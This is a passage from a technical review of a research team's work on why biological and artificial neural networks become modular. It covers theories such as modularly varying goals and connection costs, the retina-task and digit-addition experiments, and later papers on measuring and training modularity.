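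Even a correct formula would only measure the exchange between two given parts. To score a whole network, the team suggested computing the exchange for every way of splitting it in two, then dividing the average exchange by the smallest. A network of only 20 neurons has 524,287 such splits, so in practice one would have to sample them. The team also came to doubt that modules are groups of neurons, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A module might instead be a set of activity patterns spread over many neurons.

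### When a change of goal counts as modular

According to the leading biological theory, modularity in the environment produces modularity in organisms. The papers behind it relied on an intuitive sense of which changes are modular, so the team wrote a definition. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and adds them, and the task then changes to subtracting them. If the network has separate parts for reading and arithmetic, only the arithmetic part needs to change. In general, a change from goal L₁ to goal L₂ is modular if there are networks N₁ and N₂ such that N₁ does well on L₁, N₂ does well on L₂, and their parameters differ only inside one module. For simplicity, the team took "does well" to mean the best possible score and considered only networks with far more parameters than necessary.

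This definition guarantees that a modular solution exists, but not that evolution or training will find it. The team argued that they might, because modular networks have fewer parameters to change. If a network has 1,000 parameters and the relevant module has 100, adapting the module means searching a space with a tenth as many dimensions. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so with just two possible values for each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations for the network and 2¹⁰⁰ for the module. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, avoids most of this search by following the slope of the error. The team guessed that close to a solution, its running time grows somewhere between the square root of the number of dimensions and the number itself, which would make the module three to ten times faster to adapt. Far from a solution, the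 advantage is probably larger.

The argument has a gap, since nothing specifies which 100 parameters the optimiser should change. The team made a related point when a reader suggested that separate parts should be easier to train. Training uses only the overall score, so if one module works and another fails, changes that fix the bad one may well spoil the good one. The team also admitted that for some time it had overlooked the possibility that a tangled network might happen to need even fewer changes than a modular one to switch between two particular goals.

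A commenter found a problem with the definition. Networks can often do a task with about 10% of their parameters. One network with 1,000 parameters could therefore recognise cats using only 100 of them, and another could add numbers using the same 100. The 900 unused parameters could be identical in both networks, so the change from recognising cats to adding numbers would count as modular even though the goals are unrelated, and so would almost any other change of goal. The team made this problem worse by considering only networks with many spare parameters, because those networks can most easily do different tasks with the same small set of parameters.

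The commenter suggested two repairs. The first was to call a change more modular the fewer parameters it requires, but this would mostly measure how easy the tasks are. The second was to discard irrelevant parameters before applying the definition, but a network might then exploit the chosen test of relevance. The team called the objection a very good point, rejected the first repair and thought the second more promising. A good measure of information exchange might help with the second, because it could show which parts affect the output.

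### Modularly varying goals

The team's review of biology covers four explanations for modularity, and the best known is modularly varying goals (MVG). An organism faces several problems in its environment, such as finding food, moving over the ground and staying warm, and these can change independently. A population that moves to colder hills with the same prey needs better insulation but not a different digestive system. If such changes happen often, lineages with a separate system for each problem should adapt faster. Muscles, digestion and temperature regulation seem to match separate features of the environment.

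Lipson, Pollack and Suh (2002), in *On the Origin of Modular Variation*, predicted that modular designs would accompany rapid environmental change. Kashtan and Alon (2005) then reported evolving modular networks by repeatedly changing the goals. They suggested that these changes lead a population to a region where good solutions to each goal lie close together, so a few mutations can turn one into another.

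The team's main criticism was that many environments don't vary in obviously modular ways, and some hardly vary at all. Altenberg (2005) raised a deeper doubt, arguing that the advantages credited to modularity come from a match between the variation mutations produce and the direction of selection. Modules may make a match easier but don't guarantee one. If an animal's front and hind legs develop separately and selection favours longer legs all round, a mutation that lengthens all four helps more than one that lengthens only two. Altenberg's argument fits the team's definition fairly well, since modules help only when the change in the goal lines up with them.

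### Specialisation

Another reader imagined a soil microbe that lives for about a week, so that some generations are born in winter and others in summer. Its genome can include a season sensor that switches on the right behaviour, so the microbe need not evolve afresh every season. The team replied that this case belongs under its second explanation, specialisation.

On this account, modules can be useful even in a constant environment, because organisms keep evolving. If digestion and movement depend on separate genes, a mutation can improve one without damaging the other. The review's main evidence is *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, which simulated networks of genes that switch each other on and off. Modules appeared mainly when selection favoured networks with several stable patterns of gene activity, and those patterns overlapped a lot. The microbe's winter and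 summer patterns would overlap in this way if most of its genes behaved the same all year and only a small group changed with the season.

The team objected that the simulations covered only one evolutionary setting and that nobody seemed to have followed them up. It didn't plan to test specialisation because it thought MVG captures the core of the idea. That reason is questionable because biologists proposed specialisation partly to explain modules in environments that don't vary, and experiments with varying goals can't test that explanation.

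### Direct selection for modularity

Evolution might also favour modules because some tasks are practically impossible without them. Networks that learn two unrelated tasks tend to form useless connections between them that are hard to remove, a problem known as neural interference. An organism could avoid this if its genes kept the parts that handle each task separate from early in development. The brain identifies objects in one pathway and locates them in another. In simulations, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989) found that networks with this division learned both tasks more easily than undivided ones.

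*Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks* (2000) explored what happens when organisms inherit a network's layout as well as its connection strengths. The team thought this assumed what needed explaining, which is how evolution finds a modular layout among all the others. A researcher who supplies a sensible modular layout will find that it works well. If tasks required modules, tangled networks should fail at them, but in practice genetic algorithms produce tangled networks that succeed.

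In the comments, a reader made a better case for direct selection using the chemistry of cells. The cells that make stomach acid need a steady concentration of potassium, while neurons send signals by rapidly changing their potassium level. One cell can't do both, because it has only one potassium level at a time. The reader compared this to making eleven chemicals in a single well-mixed tank, where every reaction has to run at the same acidity and saltiness. A team member replied that a cell with two jobs might use a different ion for signalling, and that small neural networks seem to do several jobs at once.

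The reader's argument seems stronger. Other ions might remove one conflict, but a cell with many jobs would face many conflicts, and each compromise would make the cell worse at something. The comparison with neural networks is also weak, because artificial neurons don't share a chemical environment. Direct selection could therefore explain why bodies have different cell types without explaining anything about artificial networks.

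### Connection costs and locality

Physical links such as nerve fibres take up space and use energy, and long ones delay signals. If selection penalises links, networks should keep only the most useful ones, which will mostly join parts that work on the same problem. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, concluded that modularity evolves because it saves wiring, and that faster adaptation is only a consequence.

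The best biological evidence comes from brains and blood vessels, where evolution seems to have kept the total length of connections short. The team doubted that the number of links could explain modularity everywhere. Bacteria, for example, communicate through signalling molecules, and it isn't obvious that each additional connection burdens them much. Bushnaq still found it hard to imagine that connection costs had no effect, and objected only to treating them as the whole explanation.

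The team was more convinced by locality, the fact that distant things are harder to connect than near ones. Most cells influence their neighbours through chemical and mechanical signals, so cells that interact a lot must be close together. This limits how large a group can become, and organs seem to be the result. Locality might also explain why people can recognise modules, because a module whose cells were scattered around the body would be very hard to see.

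A reader used this point to question the comparison between organs and networks. A part can be specialised in what it does without being modular, which depends on what it connects to. Workers in a pin factory specialise because each gets better at one step, and cells may specialise for similar reasons. But cells gather into organs because food, blood and signals have to travel. If bodies could teleport oxygen and sugar, heart and digestive cells might be scattered at random, with direct links from the lungs to every cell, and still be just as specialised. Programs can do something close to this, since in many neural networks a neuron can connect to any neuron in the next layer equally easily.

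The team replied that specialisation and modularity are closely related but not the same, and that a general theory should explain both. It also noted that networks on computers are sometimes modular even though they involve no physical distance, so locality can't be the only cause. Still, the distinction matters for the team's aims, because a neuron might specialise in representing an AI's goal but connect to everything. Researchers could then find the goal but not change it without disturbing the rest of the system.

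### The natural abstraction hypothesis

This leaves open why the environment should divide into parts, and why people should recognise those parts. The team's answer drew on the natural abstraction hypothesis of its mentor, John Wentworth. Under this hypothesis, as stated in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, only a small summary of the details of most physical systems matters to things far away. These summaries are the concepts people typically use, and a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones. A thermometer reading, for example, summarises billions of air particles.

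The team identified these summaries with the interfaces between parts of the environment that can change separately. Weather affects an animal's body heat largely through a few quantities such as temperature and wind. If the climate changes, the animal can adapt by responding differently to those quantities, without changing how it recognises prey. So if the hypothesis is true, many changes in the world should be modular, and the modules that evolve in response should match concepts people already have. The team speculated that a network's abstractions might literally be modules inside it, though it called this a fairly naive guess.

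The guess is a much stronger claim than the hypothesis. A network could learn exactly the human concept of temperature and still spread it over thousands of neurons that also represent other things. Researchers might then be able to read the temperature off the network's activity, but they would have no separate part to freeze or replace. *Natural Abstractions*, a later review that formally proves several of Wentworth's results, criticises the progress, methods and alignment relevance of the programme behind the hypothesis.

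## Experiments on what makes neural networks modular

The team began its experiments by trying to reproduce the best-known evidence for modularly varying goals, which comes from Kashtan and Alon's very small evolved networks. These networks had an artificial retina four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns on the left half count as a left object, and certain patterns on the right half as a right object. The network takes all eight pixels as input and outputs the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether both objects are present.

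### The retina task

An engineer would probably build one part to check the left half, another to check the right half, and a final node to combine their outputs. If each part outputs 1 when it finds its object and 0 otherwise, the final node can add the two outputs and output 1 when the sum exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1.5 gives "left and right" and 0.5 gives "left or right", so switching between the two goals only requires changing the threshold.

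Evolution rarely finds this design when the goal stays fixed. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) notes that evolved solutions to the retina task tend not to be modular, even though dividing the problem could help evolution. Kashtan and Alon reported that when the goal regularly alternated between "and" and "or", their networks developed a left module and a right module, and only the small final part changed at each switch.

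The team's networks did not become modular under either fixed or alternating goals, across a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and ways of choosing parents. The team used simpler rules for choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon had, and did not repeat their other experiment, which evolved logic circuits. It argued that an effect general enough to explain modularity in living things shouldn't depend on such details.

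Details such as the type of mutation can matter a lot in models like these, though. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that multiply the strength of a connection with mutations that add to it. With modular goals, multiplying led to modular structures and adding did not. A likely reason is that multiplying a very weak connection by a number near one leaves it very weak, whereas adding a random amount can easily make it strong again. We don't know whether anything similar explains the team's result.

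The team had two explanations of its own. One was that repeating the same switch many times favours networks fine-tuned to that switch, and some non-modular network may make it even faster than a modular one. The other was that the search couldn't find modular solutions. Starting the population from a hand-built modular network could help tell these apart. If non-modular networks that switched faster took over, that would suggest fine-tuning. If the modular network survived, the search probably couldn't find modular solutions on its own.

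*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* describes a case where alternating goals do produce modularity. A small table of numbers turns two inputs into two outputs. Under one goal, the inputs (1, 1) must give (1, 1), and under the other, (1, −1) must give (1, −1). A tangled table that sends the average of the inputs to both outputs meets the first goal but fails the second, because the average of 1 and −1 is 0. The only table that meets both goals passes each input straight to its own output, and the model evolves towards it when the goals alternate. But this table needs no changes when the goal switches, so no tangled table could switch faster. In the retina task, something has to change at every switch, which leaves room for fine-tuning.

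### Adding a connection cost

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson used the same retina task but kept the goal at "left and right". They ran 50 trials that selected for performance alone and 50 that also selected for a low connection cost, each with 1,000 networks and 25,000 generations. The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, and it affected selection only a quarter of the time. They then switched the goal once for networks that had reached perfect performance, to see how fast those networks adapted.

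| | Performance alone | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

A penalty on connection length seems to favour modularity even without the original input layout, in which the left pixels lie close together and far from the right ones. When Clune and colleagues shuffled the input positions, the median Q score was still 0.35. Penalising the number of connections instead of their length also gave similar results.

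The Q score rose even on a task that doesn't divide into parts, where the network had to judge how many pixels were on across the whole retina. The increase was smaller than on the ordinary retina task. So part of a high score reflects sparse wiring rather than the structure of the problem. The networks that evolved with a penalty on connections also had fewer nodes and connections to adjust after a switch, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of their faster adaptation came from modularity.

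The team described this study as limiting the total number of connections in an unchanging environment. This is roughly right, but the main version penalised connection length and set no limit. More importantly, the team did not mention that Clune and colleagues also tried varying goals, which produced modular networks without any connection cost. At the most effective rate of change, modularity was about as high as with the cost, and combining the two raised it further. The effect was weaker when the goals changed too slowly. These results make it hard to accept either of the team's explanations as a general account of the retina task. The failure seems more likely to come from the rate of switching or some other detail of the team's setup.

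### The ten proposed experiments

The team's third post listed ten experiments for other people to run. By then, the team had plenty of theories but only one member coding experiments.

| Topic | Proposed experiments |
|---|---|
| Varying goals | Vary the goal at random while training an image network; repeat Kashtan and Alon's logic-circuit experiment; try subtasks that have to happen in sequence |
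| Costs and noise | Compare a penalty on all connections with one that grows with distance; add random noise to images and labels |
| Size and starting state | Test whether larger networks are more modular; measure modularity before training |
| Measures | Compare different measures of modularity on the same simple networks |
| Breadth of solutions | Test whether modular solutions tolerate small changes better; build tools to visualise this |

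In a sequential version of the retina task, the left pattern would determine what the network should look for on the right, whereas in the ordinary task both modules can work at the same time. Kashtan still had the original code for the logic circuits and seemed happy to share it.

The noise experiment is based on a difference between animals and typical neural networks. Animals receive far more information than they can use and have to discard most of it, while networks often have enough parameters to fit every quirk of their training data. A network that had to filter out noise that changed each time an image appeared might drop unneeded connections and become more modular.

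Measuring networks before training would show what training has to add. In a random network, signals might die out after a short distance, leaving distant parts nearly independent. Training would then have to build channels between them. Or every part might affect every other part, and training would have to build barriers.

### Adding two digits

The experiment on randomly varying goals extends the earlier example of a network that adds two handwritten digits, x and y. After a while, the target changes from x + y to ax + by, and the values of a and b change every so often. The network is not given a and b and can only learn them from its errors. If the picture shows 3 and 5, the first target is 8. With a = 2 and b = −1, the target becomes 2 × 3 − 5 = 1.

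A modular network would only need to change the two weights in its last layer that combine the digits, from (1, 1) to (2, −1). Because the network never sees the same goal twice, it can't become fine-tuned to one particular switch.

However, this setup may not favour separate digits as much as the team hoped. Suppose a network's last layer receives the sum u = x + y and the difference v = x − y. It can still produce any target by changing two weights, because

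ax + by = ½(a + b)u + ½(a − b)v.

For the digits 3 and 5, u is 8 and v is −2, so the new target is 0.5 × 8 + 1.5 × (−2) = 1. This network adapts as easily as the modular one, although both of its final signals mix the two digits. Randomly varying goals might still lead a network to read the digits separately in earlier layers, but targets of this form don't require it to keep them separate.

One reader tried the experiment, training some networks on x + y for 100 epochs (passes through the data). Others got new nonzero whole-number values of a and b between −8 and 8 every ten epochs, and returned to x + y for the last ten. To measure modularity, the reader kept one digit fixed, replaced the other, and calculated how much the network's activity changed relative to its size. In a modular network, activity in the part that processes the fixed digit should stay the same.

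The score averaged about 0.68 (varying by around 0.02) over four runs with the fixed goal and about 0.55 (varying by around 0.05) over roughly four runs with varying goals, a fall of about a fifth. In one or two further runs with varying goals, the network failed to learn anything useful.

The gap is large compared with the spread, so the change in training probably had some effect, but it is much less clear that it made the networks more modular. The score also falls if a network contains neurons that hardly respond to the input. For example, if two neurons go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the score is 1.41. Adding a third neuron that always has the value 2 lowers the score to 0.63, even though the network is no more modular. Networks that struggled with constantly changing goals might have become less responsive in this way. The reader was also dissatisfied with the measure and wanted someone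 to repeat the test with a better one.

### Disagreement between measures

Results for larger networks depend on the measure too. The team had cited work that found some modularity in modern trained networks. According to a footnote to the ten experiments, Daniel Filian, one of the researchers involved, said that a repeat with a different measure found no more modularity than chance would produce. In the team's own tests, a measure based on weights and one based on how strongly neurons affect each other gave very different results, and one could show significant modularity where the other showed none.

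*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* distinguishes between grouping neurons that respond similarly when the input changes and grouping neurons that affect the output similarly when someone changes their activity. The two methods can produce different groups. For example, two neurons might both detect an animal's ears, while one helps to identify cats and the other helps to judge which way the animal is facing.

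### Broad and narrow solutions

Training can reach many parameter settings that give perfect answers. In broad solutions, small changes to the parameters barely raise the error, while in narrow ones they raise it a lot. Many researchers suspect that broad solutions are easier for training to find and work better on new data. The team thought modular solutions would tend to be broader. Its first experiments on the retina task seemed to support this, but the team wanted other people to check it on different tasks and network sizes.

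McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, tried to explain what makes a solution broad. They built on Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, who had linked flat regions to lost information about the input. For a network f that fits its data perfectly and trains on squared error, a small change δᵢ to each parameter θᵢ raises the error by about

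Σₓ [Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ]²,

where the outer sum runs over the training inputs x. Take two inputs, −1 and 1, and the network f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂x. Raising θ₁ by 0.1 and lowering θ₂ by 0.1 changes nothing, because both parameters do the same job. If the network is f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂ instead, the same change shifts the output at −1 by 0.2 and raises the error by 0.04. The more independent features a network uses, and the larger they are, the narrower the solution.

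The calculation holds only close to a perfect solution. One commenter pointed out that it assumes a particular kind of error function, and that the post's example works neatly because its output is a simple weighted sum of the parameters. The commenter suspected that the post had more or less defined a "feature" as whatever makes the result hold.

The result also gives no direct reason to expect modules. If the last layer of the digit network receives (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, small changes to its weights do exactly as little harm as if it received x and y. Any link between breadth and modularity must therefore have another cause, such as modular networks needing fewer features overall.

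Bushnaq continued this line of work at Apollo Research. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that many of a network's parameters play no part in its computation and may hide its internal structure. The commenter had found a similar problem in the team's definition of modular goals, where unused parameters made unrelated tasks look modular.

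### Training networks to be modular

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, bear on the team's questions about size, connection costs and measures. They divide the neurons of a layer into clusters and calculate

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

In a network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best split they found into two clusters had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split. They found similar results for Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters. This is some evidence that size alone doesn't make a network modular, although Pythia-70m is tiny by current standards and their search may have missed better splits.

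Golechha and colleagues then fixed the clusters in advance and rewarded networks for a high C during training, which works like a connection cost on links between clusters. A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learned clock arithmetic completely with almost no weight between clusters. On CIFAR-10, the smallest circuit that recognised a given class had 61% more parameters on average in an ordinary network than in a clustered one. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 small with four clusters. About 1% of its correct predictions depended on all four, compared with about 30% for a version trained without the reward.

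C has the same weakness the team saw in the Q score, because a large weight doesn't always carry information. But Golechha and colleagues also switched clusters off, and found that one cluster in the CIFAR-10 network was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. This is better evidence of a working module than the weights alone. The experiments show that networks can be modular with little loss of performance, at least on these tasks. They don't explain why modules would arise on their own, since the researchers chose the clusters and trained the network to conform to them.

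### Noise inside the network

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), Qian, Liang and Fiete came closer to an explanation by adding noise during training. They trained a network with four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute a separate function from each input to its own output. The network did not become modular when every neuron received the same amount of noise, but its connections separated into four groups, one for each function, when more active neurons received more noise.

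For a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an expected error of

σ² Σ W² |h|^α,

where W is the weight on an outgoing connection, h is the activity of the neuron that sends the signal, and σ sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0, the noise doesn't depend on activity, and the formula becomes a simple penalty on squared weights. Such a penalty has no reason to favour modules. Suppose two neurons carry x and y, and each has one outgoing weight of 1. The squared weights add up to 2. If the neurons carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 instead, recovering x and y takes four weights of size 1/√2, whose squares also add up to 2.

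Modules appeared when α was 1 or 2, values at which the penalty depends on how active the neurons are. They did not appear in a purely linear network, even with α at 2, so how neurons respond to their inputs also matters. Qian and colleagues could also train directly on a penalty of this form, without the noise. This penalty resembles a connection cost in which links from silent neurons add nothing, which partly answers the team's objection that weights alone don't measure communication.

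The study is only indirectly relevant to the team's noise experiment, because the team proposed adding noise to images and labels, not to neurons inside the network. In small networks, stronger noise made the connections more modular but the answers worse. The training data required also grew exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task.

### Which combinations occur in the data

None of the ten experiments varied which combinations of inputs a network receives, though this affects how modular it becomes. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose neurons can't have negative activity and that are penalized for activity and for large weights. They call a network modular if each neuron responds to only one variable.

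Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A neuron that encodes one of them needs a constant of 1 added to its input to keep its activity from going negative. Two separate neurons therefore pay 1² + 1² = 2 for their constants. A single neuron that encodes the sum needs a constant of 2 if both variables can be −1 at once, and pays 2² = 4. Separate neurons are then cheaper. But if the sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs a constant of only 1 and pays 1, so mixing is cheaper. (The other energy costs cancel out.)

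For linear networks that must reproduce their inputs exactly, Dorrell and colleagues proved a condition that determines whether the most energy-efficient network is modular. It is modular if every combination of the variables' extreme values occurs in the data, even if the variables are correlated. In one test, removing a single data point turned a modular solution into a mixed one.

The pattern also held roughly in nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. One network located a single bright pixel in an image by outputting which of nine regions contained it and where in that region it was. Removing extreme combinations of the two answers caused much more mixing of the answers within neurons than introducing correlations that kept those combinations. Without the limits on activity and weights, the network didn't become modular even when the two answers were independent.

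This is roughly the kind of selection theorem the team wanted, but it covers only a narrow class of networks. It identifies the optimal solution but doesn't prove that training will reach it. It also concerns what each neuron represents rather than how much groups of neurons communicate.

The theory suggests a simple extension of the digit experiment, which is to vary the pairs of digits in the training set. If we include every pair, all the extreme combinations occur, so a network with these energy penalties should represent the two digits in separate neurons. If we left out every pair that adds up to less than five, the linear theory would favour neurons that respond to both digits.
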